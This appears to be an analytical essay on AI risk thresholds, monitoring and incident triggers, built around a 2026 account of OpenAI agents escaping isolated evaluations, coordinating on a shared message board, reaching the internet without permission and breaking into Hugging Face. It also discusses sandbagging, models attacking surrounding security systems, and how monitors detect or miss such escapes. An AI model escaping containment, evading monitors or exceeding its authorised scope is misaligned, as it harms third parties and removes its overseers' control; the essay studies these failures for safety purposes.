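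Computing power is several steps away from harm, and the amount needed to reach a given ability changes over time. If that amount halved each year, then after three years a model just under a computing-power threshold would be as capable as one that originally needed eight times as much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who believes that such efficiency gains explain a large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

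A risk threshold is a limit on the harm itself. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that a model must not raise the probability of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Such a rule takes account of everything that affects the outcome, including safeguards, attackers and defenders, but the probability is hard to estimate. No existing test can reliably distinguish a model that makes an attack causing $100 billion in damage 0.1 percentage points more likely in a given year from one that makes it 0.01 points more likely, even though the first adds an expected loss of $100 million and the second adds $10 million.

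Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on the capability thresholds. OpenAI sets only part of a risk threshold. It defines how severe a harm has to be, but requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without giving a probability, so an outsider can't check whether a capability threshold is in the right place.

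### Pairing abilities with safeguards

A model's ability shows how much damage it could do, but the risk also depends on how well the safeguards work. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) therefore pairs each risk indicator with a control indicator, which measures the safeguards. The rule has the form "if the risk indicator reaches X, the control indicator must reach Y", and the designer chooses Y to keep the remaining risk within what the organisation will tolerate.

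OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports refusal rates that could serve as a control indicator. In a set of tests that tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether 91.5% is enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If ten attempts succeeded or failed independently, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and a 99.5% chance with GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other layers of defence, such as automated classifiers that look for abuse. But the calculation shows why improving on the last model is not enough and the control indicator needs its own threshold.

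That threshold also has to rise with the model's ability. If the harm from each successful attempt doubles, the share of attempts that succeed has to fall by half, from 8.5% to about 4.3%, to keep the total risk constant. After three doublings, it has to be about 1%, so the model would have to refuse 99% of the requests.

### Why the measurement comes late

Criminals who want to misuse a model need access to it and time to plan, so developers can discover a dangerous ability well before anyone uses it to cause harm. Loss of control, in which a model acts against its developer's wishes, may leave almost no time between discovery and harm, because the test itself can give the model an opportunity to cause harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability.

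Even for misuse, several factors shorten the warning time. Safeguards take time to build, and a model can cross a threshold between rounds of tests. Tests may also understate what a model can do, because users later find better tools and prompts. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on ability. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's planned responses include relying on a cautious upper estimate of ability instead of the test result.

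OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement includes two indicators, which OpenAI labels leading and lagging. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is progress at five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, AI would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate before the lagging indicator was met. OpenAI gives the example of a new generation of models every four weeks, so about three generations would have appeared by then.

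The threshold formula from the epidemic examples also shows how much delay matters for AI. Suppose capability doubles every four months and the total delay is a year: three months until the next test, two for testing and deciding, six for building the safeguards and one for putting them in place. Capability then doubles three times before the safeguards are in place, so the threshold has to be one eighth of the dangerous level.

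| Total delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 59% | 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | 35% | 25% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |

The table gives the highest safe threshold as a share of the dangerous level. Having the safeguards ready in advance would remove six months of delay and raise the threshold from 12.5% to 35%. If the tests bring out only half of a model's real ability, the threshold has to drop from 12.5% to about 6%, the same reduction that four more months of delay would require.

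The formula is only an illustration, because it needs a number that grows steadily. Most capability thresholds are descriptions, such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", which can't be divided by eight. A designer can instead choose a lesser ability that models are likely to reach about a year earlier, and start building the safeguards when models reach it. OpenAI uses its High threshold for self-improvement this way. By the time a model reaches that threshold, the company expects to have made significant progress on the safety and security investments it will need at the Critical level.

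In cybersecurity, OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 and designated Astra Critical only about seven months later, on 1 September. If the safeguards for a Critical model took a year to build, and work on them began when a model reached High, they would have been about five months late. The company had also promised to begin work on safeguards as soon as a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, but this helps only if it can predict the crossing early enough.

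Developers may need less advance warning of some kinds of misuse. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers biological, chemical and cyber misuse relatively low-stakes if people can use a model only through the developer's own servers. Small-scale misuse would probably come first, and the developer could then withdraw the model. A lagging indicator, the number of detected abuses, would then be good enough. This argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but much weaker for a pathogen, which could do most of its damage in a single release. It also fails if someone steals the model.

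### When the tests run out of range

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so it could say only that the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was at least 16 hours.

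With a doubling time of four months and a delay of a year, a threshold of 16 hours would protect against a dangerous level of 128 hours, or about three working weeks. If the dangerous level is higher, the threshold would also have to be higher, which puts it beyond METR's reliable range. A threshold for a lower dangerous level would be within that range, but Claude Mythos Preview has already crossed it. A further year of growth could raise a model's horizon from 16 to 128 hours while METR's result remained "at least 16", just as the level display at the Texas City refinery could not show levels above its range.

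New tasks can extend the range, but they take time to create. Testers have to measure how long each task takes people, usually by paying some to do it. For 20 tasks of 128 hours, each done separately by three people, they would need 7,680 hours of skilled labour, or about four years of full-time work for one person. Testers can shorten the wait by hiring more people at once, but models keep improving in the meantime.

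OpenAI ran into a similar limit with Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, so the test could not measure the full extent of its ability. The company also worried about contamination, the possibility that the answers were in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all made public between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. But with only 20 cases, a model that solved ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 30% and 70%.

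The clearest evidence came from experts who tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. According to OpenAI, the model found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page file. It also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. Such a test can't saturate as a benchmark does, and it is much closer to the real harm. But it depends on scarce experts, and a failure would have been hard to interpret, since other experts might have obtained better results with the same model.

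### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI moved from the first warning to a restricted release in less than four weeks.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in part of its training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
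| 28 August | Restarted that run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began the release |

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), came one day after the decision and a few days after the evaluations behind it. The company restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the model's protection against theft, and began monitoring it in all applications where it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place.

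The framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards that a Critical model needs. OpenAI instead stopped only the work that did not meet the new controls. This can be read as consistent with the rule, because OpenAI had said only that it "cannot rule out" that Astra was Critical, and it described the necessary safeguards when it found that Astra was. But the rule did not say what a developer should do while it is unsure, and OpenAI had to make most of its decisions during that period.

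OpenAI had expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level, but according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the update was still pending on 18 August. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dated from 2023. OpenAI had set the threshold years in advance but worked out much of what the threshold required in the weeks after a model appeared to have reached it.

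The capability threshold did not cause all of the pauses. The two-week training pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI was therefore already tightening its research security when the first warning about Astra came, and a company without such an incident might have needed longer to respond.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the cost of the computing it covered. Detectors check each piece of text the model produces and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also warned customers that monitoring of the released model would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

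Access to Astra's hacking abilities depended on the user. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities at first. Other organisations that defend computer systems were to get access later through an OpenAI programme called Daybreak Blue, and the general public received a version that refuses requests for those abilities. These levels of access make a false alarm less harmful, because people whose work has nothing to do with hacking lose little if the restrictions turn out to be unnecessary.

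Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In Campos and colleagues' terms, a control indicator failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, confirms that the company held the model back.

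Four weeks earlier, the same kind of indicator had looked excellent. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when production safeguards were off, and the first version of Astra never did. But even 100 tests without an attempt would be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. Although ability usually carries over from one version to the next, good behaviour is not guaranteed to, so it needs to be tested again in each version.

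### Does acting on doubt cure the lag?

A developer normally tightens its safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI instead tightened them because tests could not show that Astra was still below the threshold. Waiting for confirmation would have taken another 25 days. With ability doubling every four months, it grows by about 15% in that time, so the benefit of acting early is modest by the formula. Acting early matters more for a Critical model, which can do harm while it is still in the laboratory.

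The cutoff from the discussion of false alarms also supports acting early. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability of danger is above about 5%. A company that cannot rule out the Critical level after days of testing will usually consider the probability higher than that. Astra's designation on 1 September confirmed the first warning, but one correct warning is little evidence of how often such warnings would be false.

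Precaution can't shorten the delay before the first worrying test result. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after 7 August. If the model had reached the Critical level some weeks earlier, it was under weaker controls for those weeks. Precaution also doesn't reduce the time needed to build safeguards. A developer can start the work sooner, but if the work takes six months, the developer still has to stop or accept the risk for six months.

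Saturated tests cannot rule out a dangerous ability, because a perfect score puts no upper limit on what a model can do. Once a model gets perfect scores on every test, the developer cannot rule out the ability in any of its successors either. A "cannot rule out" threshold then no longer distinguishes between models, and the safeguards it triggers become permanent.

That may be the right outcome for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A standing requirement like this can apply before any warning appears, as the positive neutral buffer does in banking. OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make such documents as rigorous as those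 in aviation or nuclear power.

### A shared limit on perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that all developers should track how well their models predict text, an indicator they can measure earlier than dangerous abilities. He proposes that they agree on limits that none of them will cross until safety methods have caught up.

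A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. For each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities that it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower value means better predictions, and zero would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty. Researchers also call this quantity the cross-entropy loss. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that Pachocki's figures come from company code that OpenAI kept out of the training data. The last column of the table converts these figures into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

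| Log-perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning | 40% |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Above 45% |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to open mathematical problems | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind | 50 to 51% |

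These small differences accumulate over a text. A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 makes a correct 100-token passage about ten billion times more probable.

Pachocki mainly argues that abilities emerge as predictions improve, and that nobody can say in advance which ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his view that OpenAI does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for it. A capability test can find only the abilities its designers thought of. Perplexity could signal that new abilities are likely, though it does not measure any particular one. Developers can also compute it throughout training, without waiting for a finished model and a round of expert tests.

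The proposal also contains a control indicator, since developers would stop at the limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes Pachocki's example of such a milestone, a successor to the present method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he names neither a first limit nor a date, and The Vanguard USA found no other developer that had agreed to a limit.

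The threshold for a falling indicator has to lie above the dangerous value. Suppose danger begins at a log-perplexity of 0.70, log-perplexity falls by 0.01 a month, and the new monitoring takes six months to develop. The threshold would then have to be 0.76, which OpenAI has already reached. The monthly rate is invented, but Pachocki reports that the company's progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026. He also expects AI to contribute to a surge of advances in training as soon as 2027, which would require a larger margin.

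Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- *Comparison between developers.* They train and test on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable.
- *Distance from real tasks.* Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- *Progress outside pretraining.* Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.
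- *An unknown floor.* Text is partly unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to zero, but nobody knows how far it can fall. Near the floor, small gains would correspond to larger leaps in ability.

Different ways of dividing text into tokens make comparison harder still. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total negative log-probability of 300. If one divides the page into 300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.0. If the other divides it into 250 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 1.2. Developers could solve this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead. They would still need a common text that none of them had trained on, perhaps one that an independent body keeps secret. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

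The third weakness is the most serious for a safety limit. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training and from reasoning models. A limit somewhat below GPT-4's score would have missed most of that progress. A binding limit on perplexity would also give developers a reason to shift effort to those later stages. Pachocki proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which could close the gap, but he does not specify which ones.

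Thresholds based on a model's error are hard to space when the lowest achievable error is unknown. A fall from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove a third of the avoidable error if that floor were 0.5, but two thirds if it were 0.65. Each equal reduction removes a larger share of the remaining avoidable error as the model approaches the floor, so equally spaced thresholds could allow a much bigger jump in ability at the end of the series than at the beginning.

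Even the shape of the curve is in some doubt. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects it may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz considers an artefact unlikely but possible. He wants every developer to publish its scores, even if nobody can compare them between companies at first, because a series of scores from one family of models would still show whether that developer's progress is speeding up.

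## Incidents and near misses as triggers in AI

Perplexity is an early indicator, but Pachocki's proposal does not yet bind any developer to act on it. An incident usually comes much later, and developers act on it more readily. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company paused part of its training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. Yet in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, OpenAI staff had already seen an agent reach the internet without permission.

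Incidents are convincing because they leave less to argue about than capability tests do. A test shows what a model can do under a tester's conditions, and a developer can dispute what follows from it. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had failed to apply required safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not been shown to do so. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet that condition, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). The incident does not settle whether GPT-5.3-Codex required the safeguards, but it makes OpenAI's defense much harder to use for later models.

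### Which incidents a rule would catch

An organisation that wants incidents to trigger safeguards has to define which ones count. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed a procedure for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. Assessors apply eight criteria in order:

1. *Causation.* Did AI help cause the incident?
2. *Scope.* Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military uses?
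3. *Immediate escalation.* Did it involve help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or loss of the developer's control? If so, it escalates even without confirmed harm.
4. *Pattern.* Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
5. *Harm.* What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
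6. *Spread.* Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. *Irreversibility.* Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. *Near miss.* Did a narrowly avoided incident reveal a weakness that other systems share?

The procedure ends in a decision to escalate the incident, alert other countries, or discard it. Gomez and colleagues tried the procedure on ten cases.

| Outcome | Incidents |
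|---|---|
| Escalate | Espionage by state-backed hackers using Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

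The procedure's designers ran this trial themselves. Nobody had independently established which of the ten cases deserved escalation, so the results can't be used to calculate a rate of misses or false alarms. Two of the five escalations, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, also depend on a generous reading of the severity scale. Neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm, and the scale has no way to combine several categories at level 3. The order of the criteria caused a problem in the ricin case. The case failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so it was never assessed against the third, which is meant for this kind of danger.

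Gomez and colleagues found that some existing rules require confirmed harm even for dangers that call for action beforehand. By their reading, California's law SB 53 treats the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer can see the theft but may never learn that it has to report it, because the harm happens elsewhere. The World Health Organization avoids this problem by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would reserve such triggers for risks that leave little time to intervene, are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and have no single observer who can see both the danger and its results.

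Rules that judge incidents one at a time miss harms that accumulate. At the peak, Grok users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. One image might score 2 or 3 on the severity scale, while millions together score 4 or 5. EU rules require banks to add up computer failures with the same root cause, and doing something similar would help AI developers. Kovacs notes in SecurityWeek that Anthropic and Meta both reported that their models had hacked real systems during evaluations, and that all these incidents involved tests by one security firm, Irregular. Each developer could treat its own case as an isolated mistake, and the common factor appears only when someone compares the reports.

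Other rules use legal terms where staff need something they can test. One trigger in the EU's AI Act is an infringement of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", which an on-call engineer can't be expected to assess. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest choosing measurable proxies in advance and testing them on real cases. A measurable threshold can still be too high. SB 53 also uses thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and a breach that harmed 10,000 people psychologically would meet neither.

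The longer study adds a fourth problem, harms that never stop. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that fires whenever such harm is present would always be on. Gomez and colleagues propose triggering on abnormal changes from a baseline instead, as banks do for fraud losses. A CUSUM would suit this, but developers would first need to agree on what to count.

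### Two months of warnings at OpenAI

The Hugging Face case shows how much warning a rule on near misses could have given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) has a timeline starting two months before the break-in, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds an alert from 27 June.

| Date | Warning | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|
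| 12 May | An agent left a note for other agents, although they were supposed to work separately | 60 |
| 26 May | An agent reached the internet without permission | 46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity | 14 |
| 4 July | Heavy use by agents shut down an internal software service | 7 |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | 3 |
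| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 0 |

At least three of these warnings reached people at OpenAI, but the company in effect judged the incidents one at a time. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 5 July, the company opened a security incident because of the outage, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and then resumed the evaluations. The leaders of that response did not know that agents had been using the service to communicate, so they repaired it without asking why the agents had overloaded it.

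The delay was therefore mainly in the decision. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). In a blog post on the same day, it wrote that they "should have". A threshold set in advance would have made it clear whether "could" or "should" was right. If the rule had been to stop a model's runs after any unauthorised internet access until someone had explained it, the trigger would have come on 26 May.

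Such a rule might have triggered often. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* quotes an anonymous employee who told TIME that models had broken out of their test environments before and that staff always tried to patch the holes. If every escape had stopped a run, OpenAI would have interrupted many runs without preventing anything. But frequent escapes are a reason to doubt the containment, and a patch removes one route without reducing the agents' tendency to look for others.

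### The pauses and the wider monitoring

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' activity, and staff began stopping the evaluations. The next day they linked the activity to the attack that Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way to execute code, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also quarantined the weights of the internal research model that had driven most of the attack.

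On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while researchers ran smaller ones to look for evidence that the models would behave as intended. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company restarted the large run on 28 August, 40 days after the alert. The 18 August announcement gave no measurable condition for restarting it, so outsiders could not check whether the evidence was sufficient.

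OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had shown how urgent they were. It also cited Astra's hacking ability as a reason for them.

The incident exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring. Before July, the company monitored the written reasoning of models in many of its large training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the evaluations where the attack began. It had also turned off other protections in those evaluations to measure the models' full hacking ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

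The new rules were tested on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. The company treated unauthorised internet access as a reason to stop, which it had not done in May.

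### How long discovery and disclosure took

Other incidents came to light after OpenAI's disclosure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then announced evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of those evaluations to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused riskier training for several weeks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website, the Medicare portal. This happened on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September.

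A dash in the table marks a date without a firm source.

| Case | Event | Discovery by developer | Disclosure | New safeguards | Event to discovery | Event to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | From 19 July | 8 days | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September, to the government | – | – | 84 days |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | By 30 July | 30 July | By 31 August | Up to 4 months | 3 to 4 months |
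| OpenAI model in training | 20 September | 20 September | By 25 September | 20 September | 15 minutes | Up to 5 days |

Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of their work at Hugging Face within 13 hours. Discovery after 15 minutes could have limited the damage, but not discovery after eight days or four months. Even the epidemiologists' target of detecting an outbreak within seven days would be far too slow for AI agents.

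The improvement between July and September is probably real, since OpenAI had added monitoring in the meantime, but the table exaggerates it. A September incident that takes four months to discover can't appear in a table compiled in November, so the delays for recent incidents will always look short. Incidents that nobody discovers are missing too. Linch argues in *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* that the Hugging Face case became known partly by luck, because the victim noticed the attack and went public.

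Late disclosure also delays other developers' safeguards. Anthropic reported its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement, although the first evaluations involved were about three months old by then. If OpenAI had published its observations in late May, Anthropic might have had a reason to review its records almost two months earlier.

### OpenAI's replay

On 29 October, OpenAI published a test in which it ran its new monitoring system on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before the point where they broke into Hugging Face.

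That would have been enough time even if staff had used all of the 30 minutes they now have to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI has also introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of the decision to stop it. The agents would have been loose for about an hour and would have been stopped more than 29 hours before the break-in.

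Diario TI's *OpenAI* points out that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI also knew the case when it designed the safeguards. During its investigation, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour involved. If those changes went into the current system, the replay tested the monitors partly on material that had shaped them. The monitors might be worse at recognising a different kind of attack.

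Even without that problem, one success would be weak evidence of the monitors' sensitivity. A system that catches only 5% of incidents would catch a single randomly chosen one 5% of the time, so one detection out of one rules out, at 95% confidence, only sensitivities below 5%. A replay of a single attack also can't measure false alarms, and it leaves out the step that failed in the summer, when people had warnings and continued the evaluations.

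The September incident is better evidence, because the model was new, the escape was real and people responded. But the monitors themselves detected it, and any incidents they missed would not appear in the record. To look for missed incidents, OpenAI sends a random 5% of the traffic that its first detectors classify as harmless to the next stage of review. This check would probably miss a single unusual message. If the same misbehaviour appeared in 60 separately sampled pieces of traffic, the chance of selecting at least one would be about 95%, though the later stages would still have to recognise it.

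### Turning near misses into a leading indicator

While a record of break-ins is a lagging indicator, a record of escapes that harmed nobody can be a leading one, which is also why the oil industry counts small leaks. This works if the minor and serious events have common causes, as they did at OpenAI. The agents at Hugging Face relied on unauthorised internet access and a shared message board, both of which had first appeared in May.

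OpenAI's investigation found two earlier indicators. During a training run that contributed to the internal research model, unauthorised communication between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems both became more frequent. A threshold on the rate of either could have led the company to stop before the evaluations began, if its monitors could have measured it at the time. OpenAI measured these rates later, with monitors it had improved for the purpose.

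The tasks that agents discussed on the message board were another clue. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These were 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. A developer can count unsolved tasks before a run starts, then remove them, limit the effort that agents may spend on them, or watch runs on them more closely.

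Near misses are also frequent enough to show a trend. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California describes the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. To use the plaintiff's count as an illustration, suppose a developer has one near miss in every 100 runs and one serious incident for every 80 near misses. In 1,000 runs, it should expect ten near misses, and the chance of no serious incident is 88%. If the risk doubles, that chance is still 78%, so the developer will probably not notice the change from serious incidents alone. But near misses rise to about 20. An alarm set at 16 near misses per 1,000 runs would detect the change 84% of the time, and at the original risk it would give a false alarm about 5% of the time.

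The calculation assumes that the ratio between near misses and serious incidents stays the same and that staff report consistently, but neither is certain. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally. If the process works, recorded near misses will increase even if the models behave no worse. A designer should therefore count events detected by monitors separately from those reported by people, and start a new baseline whenever the monitoring changes.

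Reporting also has to be safe for those who do it. International aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires developers to report near misses. In their procedure, a near miss leads only to an alert unless it meets one of the conditions for immediate escalation. That may be right for an international response, but it would often be too weak for a developer's own safeguards, because the disruption from stopping a run is small compared with the harm of a second escape.

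### How little a clean record proves

A developer with no incidents may conclude that its models are safe. How far the record supports this depends on the number of runs. If each run has a probability p of an incident, independently of the others, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

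p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Runs without an incident | Highest rate still compatible | Incidents in the next 100,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | about 0.3 |

A thousand clean runs are compatible with an incident rate as high as about one in 330. The true rate may be much lower, but the record alone can't show that. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million clean runs, which is impractical if each run takes a powerful model hours.

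The formula can also help test a safeguard. OpenAI found that its production settings can reduce a model's tendency to attack the surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. If the rate without those settings was 56%, as in the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 0.6%. Confirming a rate that low would take more than 500 runs without an attack.

Real records are usually weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because runs are seldom independent. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) recounts how METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate environments shared a message board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents that influence one another may all behave well or all badly. If 1,000 runs consist of ten groups whose members always behave alike, a clean record amounts to ten observations,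 and the highest rate compatible with it is 26%.

Missed incidents further weaken the evidence from a clean record. If monitors catch only half of all incidents, 1,000 runs without a detection are compatible with an incident rate of 0.6%. If nobody monitors the runs, as in OpenAI's July evaluations, the absence of reported incidents is almost no evidence that incidents are rare. A clean record also does not carry over to the next model.

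### Whether it takes an incident

Events in 2026 give some support to the view that institutions act only after a visible incident. OpenAI had internal warnings from May but paused its training only after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic reported its own breaches after OpenAI's disclosure. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Someone who holds this view may conclude that the most useful preparation is to have safeguards ready for when an incident makes them acceptable.

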